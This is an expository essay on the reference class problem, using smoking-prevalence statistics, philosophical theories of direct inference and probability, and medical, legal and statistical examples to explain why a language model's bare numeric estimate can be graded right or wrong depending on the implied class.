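# The unstated reference class behind a language model's estimates

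## What a reference class is and how an estimate comes to have one

The correct answer to "What percentage of adults smoke?" depends on which country and year the asker means, and on whether pipes or e-cigarettes count. Statisticians and philosophers of probability call the set of cases an estimate refers to its reference class. In this example, the class is a group of people at a certain place and time, together with a definition of smoking. Careful publications print the class next to the figure. A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer with a bare number, which leaves the reader to guess the class. The guess matters when someone grades the model, because an answer that is accurate for the world's adults looks badly wrong when compared with a figure for American cigarette smokers.

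Official figures for these classes differ widely. The main American source is the National Health Interview Survey, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) conducts every year. Using preliminary data from the 2025 survey, Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo (2026), in *Early Release of Selected Estimates*, estimated that 9.1% of US adults smoked cigarettes. Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Tobacco Product Use Among Adults*, reported that 15.1% smoked cigarettes in 2015 and 20.1% used some tobacco product, a category that includes e-cigarettes in American health statistics. Agaku (2026), in *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults, 2023–2024*, used the survey data to put that broader figure at 18.8% in 2024. Between 2015 and 2024, the share of adults who smoked cigarettes fell by about a third, while the share who used any tobacco product barely changed. Vaping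 explains much of this difference. Arrazola, Husten and colleagues, in *Notes from the Field*, found that between 2017 and 2023 the number of adults who used only cigarettes fell by about 6.8 million, while the number who used only e-cigarettes rose by about 7.2 million.

The World Health Organization (2025) estimated that 19.5% of people aged 15 and over worldwide used tobacco in 2024, down from 23.5% in 2015. These estimates exclude e-cigarettes. Its 2024 estimate for cigarettes alone is 13.8%.

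| Reference class | Share | An answer of 20% is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, cigarettes, 2025 | 9.1% | 10.9 points too high | Norris and colleagues |
| US adults, cigarettes, 2015 | 15.1% | 4.9 points too high | Phillips and colleagues |
| US adults, any tobacco product or e-cigarette, 2024 | 18.8% | 1.2 points too high | Agaku |
| US adults, any tobacco product or e-cigarette, 2015 | 20.1% | 0.1 points too low | Phillips and colleagues |
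| World, aged 15 and over, cigarettes, 2024 | 13.8% | 6.2 points too high | WHO |
| World, aged 15 and over, any tobacco, 2024 | 19.5% | 0.5 points too high | WHO |
| World, aged 15 and over, any tobacco, 2015 | 23.5% | 3.5 points too low | WHO |

So 20% is nearly exact for one class and more than double the measured figure for another. The share of American adults who smoked cigarettes was last about 20% around 2005, the year for which *Current Cigarette Smoking Among Adults* (Jamal, King and colleagues, 2016) reported 20.9%. Yet 20% is an unsurprising answer today. The Pan American Health Organization put "1 in 5 adults" in the headline of its release on the world figures, *WHO tobacco trends report*. CDC's page *Current Cigarette Smoking Among Adults in the United States* also includes the phrase "nearly 1 in 5", but it refers to Americans who used any tobacco product in 2022, not just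 cigarettes.

### The choices that fix a class

In practice, five choices determine a reference class: population, place, time, definition and data source. Even "adults" can mean different populations, since the CDC counts people from age 18 and the WHO from age 15. Tobacco use differs much more between narrower groups. In Agaku's figures for 2024, 24.1% of American men and 13.9% of women used some tobacco product, as did 42.8% of people with a GED, a certificate equivalent to a high-school diploma. Only 3.4% of 18- to 24-year-olds smoked cigarettes, compared with 13.3% of people aged 45 to 64.

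How much the definition matters can depend on the place. WHO's South-East Asia and Western Pacific regions had almost the same rate of tobacco use in 2024, 23.4% and 22.9%. For cigarettes alone the rates were 5.9% and 22.2%, because most tobacco users in South-East Asia do not smoke tobacco. An answer of "about 22%" would be close for both regions if the question was about all tobacco use, but badly wrong for South-East Asia if it was about cigarettes. The year matters too, because a source can easily be old enough for the rate to have changed a lot since. WHO puts world tobacco use at 33.1% in 2000, more than thirteen points above its 2024 figure.

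Definitions are harder to keep track of than places or years because they are often in footnotes. CDC defines a current cigarette smoker as someone who has smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life and now smokes every day or some days. Small changes in wording can change the result. Hu, Neff and colleagues (2016), in *Tobacco Product Use Among Adults*, found that 21.3% of US adults in 2013–2014 used tobacco every day or some days, and 25.5% when they included people who used it "rarely". A label can also stay the same while its definition changes. "Any tobacco product" in the 2015 American survey included pipes and hookahs; the 2024 survey didn't ask about those but did cover nicotine pouches, so the two American tobacco rows in the table do not use exactly the same definition. WHO excludes both pouches and e-cigarettes, and its 2024 estimate for the United States is 15.6%, about three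 points below Agaku's.

Strictly, the data source is a way of measuring a class rather than part of the class, but it belongs on the list because choosing a source usually settles several of the other choices. A reader who takes the number from the CDC page above has settled on 2022, perhaps without noticing. Another federal survey, SAMHSA's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, covers people aged 12 or older (SAMHSA, *2025 NSDUH Annual National Report*, 2026). Varkiani (2026) gives its 2025 figure for cigarettes as 12.4%, compared with 9.1% in the household survey. Including teenagers should if anything lower the figure, since few 18- to 24-year-olds smoke, so the gap probably comes from differences in the questions and in the people reached. A Gallup poll reported in August gives 11% (Brenan, *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*, 2026). Figures from a single source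 can also change. WHO recalculates its whole series back to 2000 for every edition and warns readers not to compare editions, so the world's rate for 2015 depends on the edition.

### The statistic is a separate choice

Even after the class is settled, an estimate depends on which statistic is computed over it. Agaku found that 74.1% of American cigarette smokers smoked daily and averaged 21.0 packs in 30 days, while the others averaged 3.2 packs. Those figures imply a mean of about 16 packs per smoker, or about 1.6 packs per adult when non-smokers are included. The median adult, the one in the middle when all adults are ranked by consumption, smoked none, since nine in ten do not smoke. Two people who agree on the class and on every fact about it may therefore disagree about how much the typical American adult smokes in a month. One may answer "nothing", using the median, and the other "a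 pack and a half", using the mean.

Shares and counts can even move in opposite directions. Between 2000 and 2005, by WHO's estimates, the share of the world's men who used tobacco fell from 49.8% to 45.3%, while their number rose slightly, from 1.037 to 1.040 billion, because the population grew. WHO's headline rates are also age-standardised, which means they show what the rate would be if every country had the same mix of ages. The adjustment barely changes the global rate (19.5% with it, 19.7% without), but it raises France's from 28.3% to 33.6%. If a model answered "28%" for France, a grader using the standardised figure would judge it more than five points too low. Specifying the reference class more carefully would not explain the difference, because both figures cover the same people in the same year and use the same definition.

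### Class mismatch and estimation error

In this report, an estimate is a number that someone offers for a quantity without measuring it. The true value is the measured figure for one class, such as an official survey result. That figure has its own sampling error. For example, the 2025 figure for American cigarette smoking is 9.1%, with an interval from 8.6% to 9.7%, so an estimate of 9.5% should not be counted as wrong.

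A base rate is how often something occurs in a reference class. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give this a compact form. Take a universe of elements, for instance all people; a property *F* that each element either has or lacks, for instance smoking; and a subset *S* of the universe. The subset is the reference class, and the base rate is

$$\Pr[F(e)=1 \mid e \in S],$$

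the probability that an element *e* drawn from *S* has the property. With enough data one can measure this for any large *S*. The data alone do not determine which *S* to use, and that is the philosophical problem behind the term.

A question is underspecified when it leaves open at least one choice that affects the true answer. "What percentage of adults smoke?" leaves open nearly all such choices. A stated-class question gives the class in full, such as "What percentage of US civilians aged 18 or over, living in households, smoked cigarettes every day or some days in 2025?" The candidate classes are those that a reasonable person asking the underspecified question could have meant, listed before anyone looks at the answers.

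Suppose now that an asker means class *A*, whose true value is *a*, and that the answer *x* refers to class *B*, whose true value is *b*. The gap between answer and truth then splits in two:

$$x - a = (x - b) + (b - a).$$

The first part, *x* − *b*, is estimation error, the gap that remains when the estimate and the true value refer to the same class. The second part, *b* − *a*, is class mismatch, which arises only when they refer to different classes. If a model answers 20% and the asker meant American cigarette smoking in 2025, the total gap is 10.9 points. If the model's number refers to world tobacco use in 2024, estimation error is 0.5 points and class mismatch is 10.4. If it refers to American cigarette smoking in 2015, estimation error is 4.9 points and class mismatch is 6.0. If it refers to what the asker meant, all 10.9 points are estimation error. The answer is 20% in all three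 cases, so the asker can't tell from the number alone which one applies.

An error in the estimate and a mismatch in reference class can also cancel. Suppose a model answers 10% when estimating the share of adults worldwide who smoke cigarettes. That is 3.8 points too low, but it looks accurate next to the 9.9% of American adults who smoked cigarettes in 2024, because the American rate is 3.9 points below the global one.

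The choice of reference class affects how we measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities or intervals match how often they prove right over a set of cases. A forecaster who gives 90% intervals is well calibrated if about nine in ten contain the true value. An interval of 18% to 21% contains the rate of tobacco use worldwide but misses the rate of cigarette smoking in the US by a wide margin, so whether it counts as correct depends on which class the grader chose.

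### Priors and sampling frames

A reference class is easy to confuse with a Bayesian prior, which is a belief about a quantity, usually expressed as a probability distribution, that someone holds before seeing the data. The reference class determines which quantity the belief is about. Suppose two people are estimating the share of Americans who smoked cigarettes in 2025, and one expects around 15% while the other expects around 8%. They have the same reference class but different priors. When a survey puts the figure at 9.1%, both should move towards it, but the result gives neither of them a reason to switch to estimating the share of smokers worldwide. People may confuse the two ideas because a base rate often serves as a prior. For example, a doctor who knows nothing about a new patient might use the American reference class to set a prior of 9.1% that the patient smokes.

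A sampling frame is the list from which a survey draws its respondents, such as a register of household addresses. It should match the reference class but rarely does so perfectly. The American household survey leaves out people in institutions and in the military, as Phillips and colleagues note, though most people who ask about "US adults" presumably mean to include prisoners and soldiers. Some of the people selected also don't take part, and the response rate in 2024 was 47.9%. Statisticians weight the answers to correct for this as well as they can. The gap between frame and class is wider for the world figures, because only about one in three of the national surveys that WHO collected aimed to represent everyone aged 15 and over, and the rest had to be estimated with a statistical model.

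### Where a language model's number comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, a neural network takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers that developers first tune by training the network to predict text and then adjust further, for instance by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Text about smoking contains figures for many reference classes, often without stating the class nearby. The digits that follow the question depend on all of this and on the exact wording of the conversation.

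The model doesn't have to settle on a class before it produces a number. Many current models write out their reasoning or search the web before they answer, and the text may include a line that restricts the question to American adults, though the written reasoning can be an incomplete account of what led to the answer. Where no such line exists, "the class the model used" is shorthand for the implicit reference class, the class that best explains an estimate when neither the question nor the answer states one. It is a description that fits the output, and inferring it with any confidence takes a whole set of answers, because a single answer can be very misleading. Suppose a model answers 14% because its training left it halfway between the 9.1% for American cigarette smoking and the 18.8% for American tobacco use. The closest match in the table is the world's cigarette smokers, at 13.8%,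 but that class had no part in producing the number.

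## Why no single class is the correct one

Underspecified questions would be easy to grade if one reference class were always the right one. Philosophers have looked for a rule that picks out the right class since the nineteenth century, mostly for the harder question of how probable something is for a particular person. In a book first published in 1866, the English logician John Venn considered how likely a man called John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer, is to live another year. Smith belongs to three groups, and Venn supposed a different one-year survival rate for each: 98 in 100 for men aged thirty, 90 in 100 for residents of India, and only 20 in 100 for men with cancer.

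The three figures can all be correct because each describes a different group, but that is a problem for anyone who wants a single number for Smith. Venn contrasted this with ordinary logic. If no man with Smith's kind of cancer lives five years, then Smith won't live twenty, and no true statement about thirty-year-olds or residents of India can contradict that. Percentages don't settle his case this way. A person has indefinitely many attributes, each of which puts him in another class, and Venn concluded that choosing one for Smith is "to a great extent arbitrary".

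Custom often makes the choice of class hard to notice. Venn observed that people nearly always take statistics for a healthy man from men of his age in his country, and that most never notice they have chosen a class. Insurers put people with tuberculosis in a separate class and charged them much more, because the disease changed the death rate so much. Venn found no customary class for the chance that a house burns down. One could count all buildings, only dwellings, or only houses with stoves or a lot of wood in them.

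### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its standard formulation in 1949 and proposed dealing with it by using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Venn had already recommended something similar, as long as the class was not so narrow that it left too few cases.

The rule governs what philosophers call direct inference, the step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one of its members. The philosopher Paul Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* (2012), illustrates it with a neighbour's dog named Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, and one knows nothing else of relevance, one may infer that the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. In symbols, let *R* be the reference class, *T* the set of things with the property in question, and *c* the individual. Then

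$$c \in R \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{freq}(T \mid R) = r \quad \text{give a reason to conclude} \quad \mathrm{PROB}(c \in T) = r.$$

The reason is defeasible, which means that further information can override it. On Reichenbach's approach, a different frequency in a subset of *R* overrides it if *c* also belongs to that subset. For example, 9.9% of American adults smoked cigarettes in 2024, which gives a reason to put the probability that a particular 20-year-old American smoked at 9.9%. But only 3.4% of 18- to 24-year-olds did, and that figure overrides the first for anyone who knows both.

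Most theories of direct inference include some preference for more specific information, but for a long time few people explained why this is a good idea. Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, argued that this preference produces the most accurate probabilities when every relevant frequency is known exactly. For example, someone predicting tobacco use among Americans will do better by assigning 24.1% to each man and 13.9% to each woman than by assigning 18.8% to everyone.

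### Overlapping classes

The rule works when one class lies inside another, but it gives no answer when two classes only overlap. In one of Thorn's examples, 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live at least twelve years. Flint, a dachshund, belongs to both groups. Neither contains the other, and the owner has no figures for dachshunds. In such cases, Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion and collecting data on the overlap.

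That is sound advice for a scientist with time and money, but other people have to decide before the data arrive. Thorn suggests that the owner could reasonably conclude that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, an approach that the philosopher Henry Kyburg and his co-author Choh Man Teng also took. Even this range goes beyond the evidence, because the rates in two classes place no limits on the rate in their overlap unless one of them is 0% or 100%. Dachshunds could in principle live longer than small dogs and boarhounds generally do.

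In a later paper, *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (2019), Thorn derived a single number. Robert lives in an apartment building where 60% of people in south-facing flats own a car and 40% of people on the third floor do, and his flat is both. Pair every resident of a south-facing flat with every resident of the third floor, and keep only the pairs in which both people own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself belongs to this set whether he owns a car or not. If the two rates are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the share of these pairs who own cars is

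$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)},$$

because the number of pairs who both own cars is proportional to *r*₁*r*₂ and the number who both lack one is proportional to (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂). For 0.6 and 0.4 the result is 0.5. Thorn argues that this set of pairs is more specific than either original class, so the usual preference for specific information justifies using it.

An answer of 0.5 seems fair to Robert, but the formula can go badly wrong when both rates are low. Suppose a researcher wants the probability that an American woman with a GED used some tobacco product in 2024, and has only Agaku's separate rates, 13.9% for women and 42.8% for people with a GED. The formula gives 10.8%, which is lower than the rate for all women, even though people with a GED use tobacco at more than twice the national rate of 18.8%. This happens because the formula leaves out the national rate. A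 researcher would get the same result by assuming a national rate of 50% and treating sex and schooling as independent, both among users and among non-users. With the same independence assumption and the real national rate, the answer is about 34%. Both numbers are estimates, and only a survey of women with GEDs could show which is closer.

### Classes that are too narrow

Taken literally, a preference for narrow classes leads to a class with one member. In the class that contains only Flint, the share of members with fleas is either 0% or 100%. Reichenbach's demand for reliable statistics doesn't clearly exclude this class, since one can be certain that the frequency is one or the other. If the statement that it is either 0% or 100% could override statistics about broader classes, it would override all of them, and direct inference would never produce anything useful. *The Specific Evidence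 Rule* raises the more basic objection that a one-member class lacks the generality that makes a reference class scientific.

Kyburg's remedy was to express every frequency as an interval and to let a narrower class override a broader one only if the narrower class's interval doesn't contain the broader one's. Thorn gives the example of a person from southern California. If exactly 25% of Californians have a degree, and we know only that between 10% and 40% of southern Californians do, then the statewide figure stands. If the southern range were 30% to 40%, it would override the 25%. For a class with only one member, the interval runs from 0 to 1, which contains every other interval, so that class never overrides another.

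John Pollock, another American philosopher, instead used what he called nomic probabilities, which depend on the laws of nature rather than on a count of actual cases. On his account, a narrower class takes precedence over a broader one when the two lead to inconsistent conclusions. Thorn argues that Kyburg's and Pollock's conditions both allow some inferences that they should rule out, and prefers to use expected frequencies. An expected frequency is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by their probabilities. For the class that contains only Flint, the possible frequencies are 0% and 100%. If the probability that Flint has fleas is 5%, the expected frequency is also 5%, so this class no longer conflicts with the class of all dogs.

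Gerrymandered classes are a more stubborn difficulty. One such class contains Flint and every dachshund that dies before the age of twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members live to twelve, but nobody should use it to predict how long Flint will live. Kyburg pointed out this kind of case in 1961, and one can construct a similar class for any individual and any property. The standard response is to allow only "projectable" properties, meaning those that support generalisations from observed cases to new ones. Thorn complains that earlier theories didn't explain this notion, and proposes criteria for which statistics are relevant. Whatever the criteria, someone has to rule out the gerrymandered classes before looking for the narrowest of those that remain.

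Thorn thinks these difficulties don't show that direct inference is subjective. In his view, people who call the reference class problem a decisive objection usually only describe it, and some of their scepticism depends on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. This is a fair point, because a puzzle about which of several figures to use doesn't prove that no good rule exists, and in the case of the 20-year-old American one plainly does. But the objectivity Thorn defends is relative to what a person knows. Two people with the same evidence should reach the same probability, and someone who also learns that Flint is a dachshund should reach a different one. There may still be no single class, and no single probability, that belongs to Flint regardless of anyone's evidence.

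### Hájek's argument that every theory has the problem

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that rejecting frequentism, the theory that a probability is just a frequency in some class, doesn't avoid the reference class problem. Many philosophers had regarded the problem as a fatal flaw in frequentism, so they could hope to escape it by adopting another theory of probability.

1. An event can fall under many descriptions, and its probability can change from one description to another.
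2. A theory that explains why probabilities should guide what people believe and do has to connect them to something, such as frequencies, symmetries, evidence or physical conditions.
3. Each such connection depends on how someone describes the case, so the theory has its own version of the reference class problem.
4. A theory can avoid the problem by dropping the connection, but then it no longer explains why anyone should rely on a probability.

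The third premise needs the most argument, and Hájek defends it for four families of theory. The classical theory defines a probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, which requires a way to divide up the cases. For two tosses of a coin, one could list three possibilities (no heads, one head, two heads), which makes the probability of two heads one third, or four (each sequence of heads and tails), which makes it one quarter. Almost everyone prefers the list of four, but symmetry alone doesn't justify that choice. Logical theories treat a probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, so the result depends on which evidence one includes and on the language used to state it.

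Propensity theories treat a probability as a physical tendency of some set-up to produce an outcome, like the tendency of a die to land on six. If the tendency is one that appears in repeated trials, a propensity theorist has to say what counts as repeating the set-up. For John Smith, a second trial could require another man of thirty, or another man of thirty with cancer. The theorist could reply that the tendency depends on the complete state of the world at that moment. This avoids choosing a class, but it makes the tendency impossible to measure.

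Subjectivist theories treat probabilities as degrees of belief, or credences. The most permissive ones require only that a person's credences follow the rules of probability. Arjun Devanesan, a philosopher at King's College London, has pointed out that this allows a person to be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they are 1% sure that it won't. A subjectivist can exclude such beliefs by requiring credences to match known frequencies, but then has to explain which frequencies to match when several apply.

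Hájek calls the theories of probability that avoid the reference class problem "no-theory" theories. That is a little harsh on subjectivists, who can answer that evidence constrains people's beliefs through updating. But to update on past cases, people have to judge which ones resemble the new case, and that is very similar to choosing a class.

Hájek then divides the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is what makes one probability the true probability of an event. He thinks that this question rests on a mistake, because probability is basically conditional: it is always the probability of one thing given another. Textbooks usually define conditional probability in terms of unconditional ones,

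$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(B)},$$

and Hájek reverses the order by taking P(*A* | *B*) as the starting point. The probability that John Smith survives the year given that he is thirty, and the probability given that he has cancer, are then two separate facts. They conflict no more than the distances from London to Paris and from London to Rome do.

Hájek concedes that his proposal does not solve the epistemological problem of which of these conditional probabilities a person should use. Conditioning on everything one knows about Smith would require statistics for people who match him in every known respect. No one has those statistics, and a class that matches him closely enough may contain only Smith.

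### Probabilities as model predictions

Benedikt Höltgen argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) that every probability is the output of a prediction method. The method reduces a situation to a simplified description *x*, then uses a function p(*x*, *A*) to turn that description into a number for an event *A*. Using a reference class is the special case in which *x* is a category, such as "man aged thirty", and the function looks up a frequency in a table. A weather simulation is also a prediction method, even if its inputs are so detailed that they never occur twice.

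On this view, even casino probabilities depend on a method. A gambler who knows only that a roulette wheel is fair gives every number the same chance. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that made better predictions and used it successfully in casinos. The wheel's probabilities seem objective because hardly anyone has information that would improve on them.

Höltgen also thinks that Hájek's appeal to conditional probability is insufficient, because stating the class doesn't always determine the number. Hájek supposed that a frequentist could at least state the probability that John Smith will live to 61, given that he is an Englishman of 50 with tuberculosis. But two mortality tables can give different figures for the same description. Similarly, machine learning models trained on the same data and with the same average accuracy can disagree about individual cases.

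Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem". Probabilities are useful when they correctly predict how many events in some set will happen. Different methods do this for different sets, so people can choose a method they expect to work for the sets they care about. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, a figure that presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks she was right to regard it as her own risk, so long as she understood that it depended on the doctors' method and that other methods would have given other numbers.

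This is a good answer for an insurer, who cares about the total number of claims from a known group of customers. It helps Jolie less, because she had one decision to make and "the sets she cares about" doesn't describe anything definite. Höltgen admits that for a few decisions with very high stakes it is too much to hope that the predictions will match the outcomes, and says only that a method's good record gives some reason to trust its next prediction. Hájek and Höltgen agree that no event has one true probability, but they disagree about whether the remaining choice is a problem. It clearly is one for a person who has to make that choice once, when several good methods give different answers.

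### One patient's risk

Doctors often face this choice, and two philosophers of medicine have disagreed about what it involves. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, starts from a chart that doctors use to explain statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In one low-risk population, 3% of people will have a heart attack within ten years if they don't take a statin, and 2% will if they do. A doctor may tell a patient from this population that her own risk is 3% and that the drug will lower it to 2%, but it isn't obvious what that would mean.

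Fuller argues that doctors are usually mistaken to treat the 3% as a propensity, a physical fact about the patient. Heart attacks result from biological mechanisms that may not involve chance at all. If they don't, each patient's true risk is either 0% or 100% and the average describes nobody. Even if chance does play a part, risks of heart attack or stroke range from under 1% to over 50% in common groups of patients, so an average can be far from a given person's risk. The studies also count outcomes in a group, much as one would count the coloured balls in an urn, and the patient is like a ball drawn at random. They don't examine the physical makeup that would give her a propensity.

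Fuller instead reads the 3% as a rational credence, the degree of belief a doctor should have if the study is the only evidence. It expresses uncertainty about the patient, including how she differs from the others in the study. The statin's benefit is then the difference between two credences, 3% if she doesn't take it and 2% if she does. This interpretation also avoids a mistake that the chart encourages. The chart shows the drug saving one person in a hundred from a heart attack, but trials measure only the net effect, so the drug might prevent heart attacks in 3% of people and cause them in 2%.

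Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that calling the doctor's number a credence doesn't help the doctor choose it. If the patient also smokes, has diabetes or is an athlete, she belongs to several classes with different rates. Devanesan gives the example of a patient who takes two drugs. Doctors may know what each drug does by itself, but together the effects could add up, cancel out or do harm. Without evidence about how the drugs interact, he says, the doctor has no rational credence to adopt. He recommends estimating individual risks with causal models, which represent how the different factors produce the outcome, and using population statistics to build them.

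Devanesan is right that a change of interpretation can't select a class, but Fuller partly anticipated this objection. He assumed that the doctor had no other evidence, suggested that a doctor with more could treat the 3% as a starting point and update it, and admitted that his proposal left part of the problem unresolved. But to update on the patient's diabetes, the doctor needs to know how much diabetes changes the risk in people otherwise like her, and that again requires the missing data on overlapping classes. Devanesan's own position also has a gap. He says that a person who has to act must have a credence to act on, but also that no credence is rational in the two-drug case. A causal model could fill this gap, but in that case, by assumption, no one knows enough to build one.

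### Asking for "the" probability

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that statements about the probability of a single event are problematic because they don't specify a reference class. Vranas (2001) replied that they make sense and are unambiguous without one. Vranas has a point about meaning, since everyone understands what a friend believes when the friend is 70% sure that it will rain tomorrow. But the class matters when someone asks why the figure is 70% rather than 40%, or tries to check it.

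For a question about a group, stating the class largely solves the problem, because a survey can then estimate the answer. Neither Venn nor Hájek suggests otherwise. But a question about one person can remain open even when the asker has described the person completely. Each further detail about John Smith puts him in more classes, and soon there are no statistics for the combination. The asker can specify what the probability should be conditional on, or say what decision depends on it.

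Some answers are better than others even though no single class is correct. For someone who knows that a particular American is 20, 3.4% is a better estimate of the probability that they smoke than 9.9%. The separate rates for women and for people with GEDs leave much more room for disagreement about a woman with a GED. If a doctor says that three in a hundred people like the patient will have a heart attack within ten years, researchers can check the claim as long as the doctor can say what "like the patient" means.

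## When a choice of class is defensible

A doctor who quotes a figure for "people like you" has to decide how closely those people should resemble the patient. Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but this helps only partly because it doesn't specify how reliable the statistics have to be. Statisticians treat the question as a trade-off between a close match and a large number of cases, and in simple examples they can calculate which class will give the better estimate.

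### How narrow is too narrow

Suppose a health officer wants to know what share of adults in one small town smoke. The true rate is 20%. A local survey reached 25 randomly chosen adults. A state survey reached 10,000, and the rate across the state is 14%.

One way to compare the two sources is by their expected squared error, which is the squared gap between the estimate and the true value, averaged over all the samples the survey could have drawn. For a class with rate *p* and *n* cases, random sampling contributes *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to this error. If the class's rate differs from the rate the officer wants to estimate, the error also includes the square of that difference.

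$$\text{town: } \frac{0.20\times 0.80}{25}=0.0064 \qquad \text{state: } (0.20-0.14)^2+\frac{0.14\times 0.86}{10{,}000}\approx 0.0036$$

In this case, the state survey is more accurate even though it covers the wrong people. Its typical error is about six percentage points, almost all from class mismatch, while the local survey's is eight, all from estimation error.

More local answers would reverse the result, because 0.16/*n* drops below 0.0036 once *n* passes about 44. This threshold depends heavily on how far the town's rate is from the state's. The local survey would need nearly 390 adults to do better if the state's rate were 18%, but only twelve if it were 8%.

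The officer can't do this calculation without already knowing the town's rate. If five of the 25 adults say they smoke, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 39%. That range includes the state's 14%, so the officer can't even be confident that the town is unusual.

The calculation also assumes that the officer wants the town's rate. For the state's rate, the local survey's expected squared error would rise to 0.0100 and the state survey's would fall to about 0.00001. Narrowing the class leaves fewer cases, so it is defensible only when the question is about the narrower group.

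Liu and Meng (2015), in *There is Individualized Treatment. Why Not Individualized Inference?*, put the same trade-off in a general form. Their imaginary patient, Mr. Payne, is 50, weighs 200 pounds and exercises once a month, and his doctor wants to use a clinical trial to predict how he will respond to a new treatment. The doctor could average over everyone in the trial, or only over patients of Payne's age, or only over those who also share his blood pressure, and so on. Let *μ*ᵣ be the true average response of patients who match Payne on the first *r* characteristics, and let a hat mark the doctor's estimate of it from the trial. Matching on one more characteristic then improves the prediction, on average, by

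$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Ave}\big[(\mu_{r}-\mu_{r+1})^2\big]}_{\text{gain in relevance}}-\underbrace{\Big(\mathrm{Ave}\big[(\hat\mu_{r+1}-\mu_{r+1})^2\big]-\mathrm{Ave}\big[(\hat\mu_{r}-\mu_{r})^2\big]\Big)}_{\text{loss in robustness}}.$$

A negative result means the extra match does more harm than good. For the health officer, going from the state to the town gives roughly 0.0036 − 0.0064 = −0.0028.

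The formula is hard to use because it contains the true averages, which the doctor doesn't have. The result also depends on the order in which the doctor adds characteristics, and Liu and Meng consider choosing that order an even harder problem. And since the formula averages over patients, the best stopping point for the trial as a whole could be a bad one for Payne. Liu and Meng write that no consensus exists on the right degree of matching, and call the answer the "Holy Grail" of statistical inference.

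### Rules for choosing a class

Courts have to choose reference classes too. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) imagines a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. A low background risk helps her case, so her lawyers may compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The other side may point out that she smokes or takes hormone supplements, and compare her with women who do the same. Both classes sound reasonable, and a jury has no obvious way to decide between them.

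Cheng, a law professor, proposes treating each class as a statistical model. A class that uses too many attributes is like a curve that bends to pass close to every data point. It fits the noise in the old data and so predicts new data badly, which statisticians call overfitting. A class that is too broad misses real differences. Statisticians already have criteria for choosing between models, and Cheng's full essay, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), recommends that courts borrow them. The best known is the Akaike Information Criterion,

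$$\mathrm{AIC}=2k-2\ln L,$$

where *k* is the number of quantities that the model estimates from the data and *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to those data. Lower scores are better. Suppose the health officer's local survey finds five smokers among 25 adults. Giving the town its own rate reduces the second term by about 0.7 but adds 2 to the first, so a single rate for everyone scores better. If a larger local survey also found 20%, the town would earn its own rate at about 75 adults. This is more than the earlier threshold of 44 because that calculation used the true gap between town and state, and chance tends to make the gap in a sample wider than the true one.

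Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the best model for a given phenomenon, but thinks courts only have to decide which side's class is better. The proposal's main weakness is that if both sides offer classes that favor their own case, the court can only pick the less bad one. Lawyers who know the criterion can also search for whichever class scores well and helps their client most.

The mathematician James Franklin, in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), called Cheng's approach workable but doubted that simplicity deserves so much weight. Simple models often do well in physics, but there is less reason to expect them to in economics. He suggested starting with the features of the case instead. A feature is relevant if it correlates with the outcome, as the number of bathrooms does with the price of a house. The right class is the set of cases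 that share all of the case's relevant features. This corrects Reichenbach's rule in one respect, because narrowing a class by an irrelevant feature, such as the street number, removes cases without improving the estimate.

Franklin also checks whether the class is large enough. In one example, 18 of 20 cars on a surveillance video went through a red light, which suggests a 90% chance that the defendant's car did too. But with so few cars, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. When the ideal class is too small or empty, one has to return to wider classes, whose rates may conflict, as those for small dogs and boarhounds do. Franklin calls that problem "unsolved". His method therefore works best where the choice of class was already easiest, when there are plenty of cases just like the one at hand.

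### Averaging instead of choosing

The health officer could also combine the two surveys. Give the local survey a weight *w* and the state survey the rest. If we ignore the tiny sampling error in the state survey, the expected squared error is

$$0.0064\,w^2+0.0036\,(1-w)^2,$$

which is smallest at *w* = 0.36. There it equals about 0.0023, less than for either survey alone. If the local survey found 20%, the combined estimate would be 16.2%.

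Finding the best weight again requires knowing the true gap between town and state. Hierarchical models instead use surveys from many towns to estimate how much towns typically differ. The estimate for a town with few answers is then close to the average for all towns, while a town with many answers keeps roughly its own rate. Statisticians call this "borrowing strength".

But the officer still has to decide which towns to borrow from. They could be all the towns in the state, only its mining towns, or towns of a similar size across the country, and each group could lead to a different estimate. *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference* (2020) treats this choice as a central difficulty in comparing large numbers of dissimilar cases, and warns that even a careful method can go wrong if it ignores which cases are relevant. Liu and Meng explain that the data offer limited help because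 a large set of surveys contains thousands of differences between people in the same town and perhaps a few hundred between towns, but only one overall average. Nobody can use the same surveys to check an assumption about how such averages vary.

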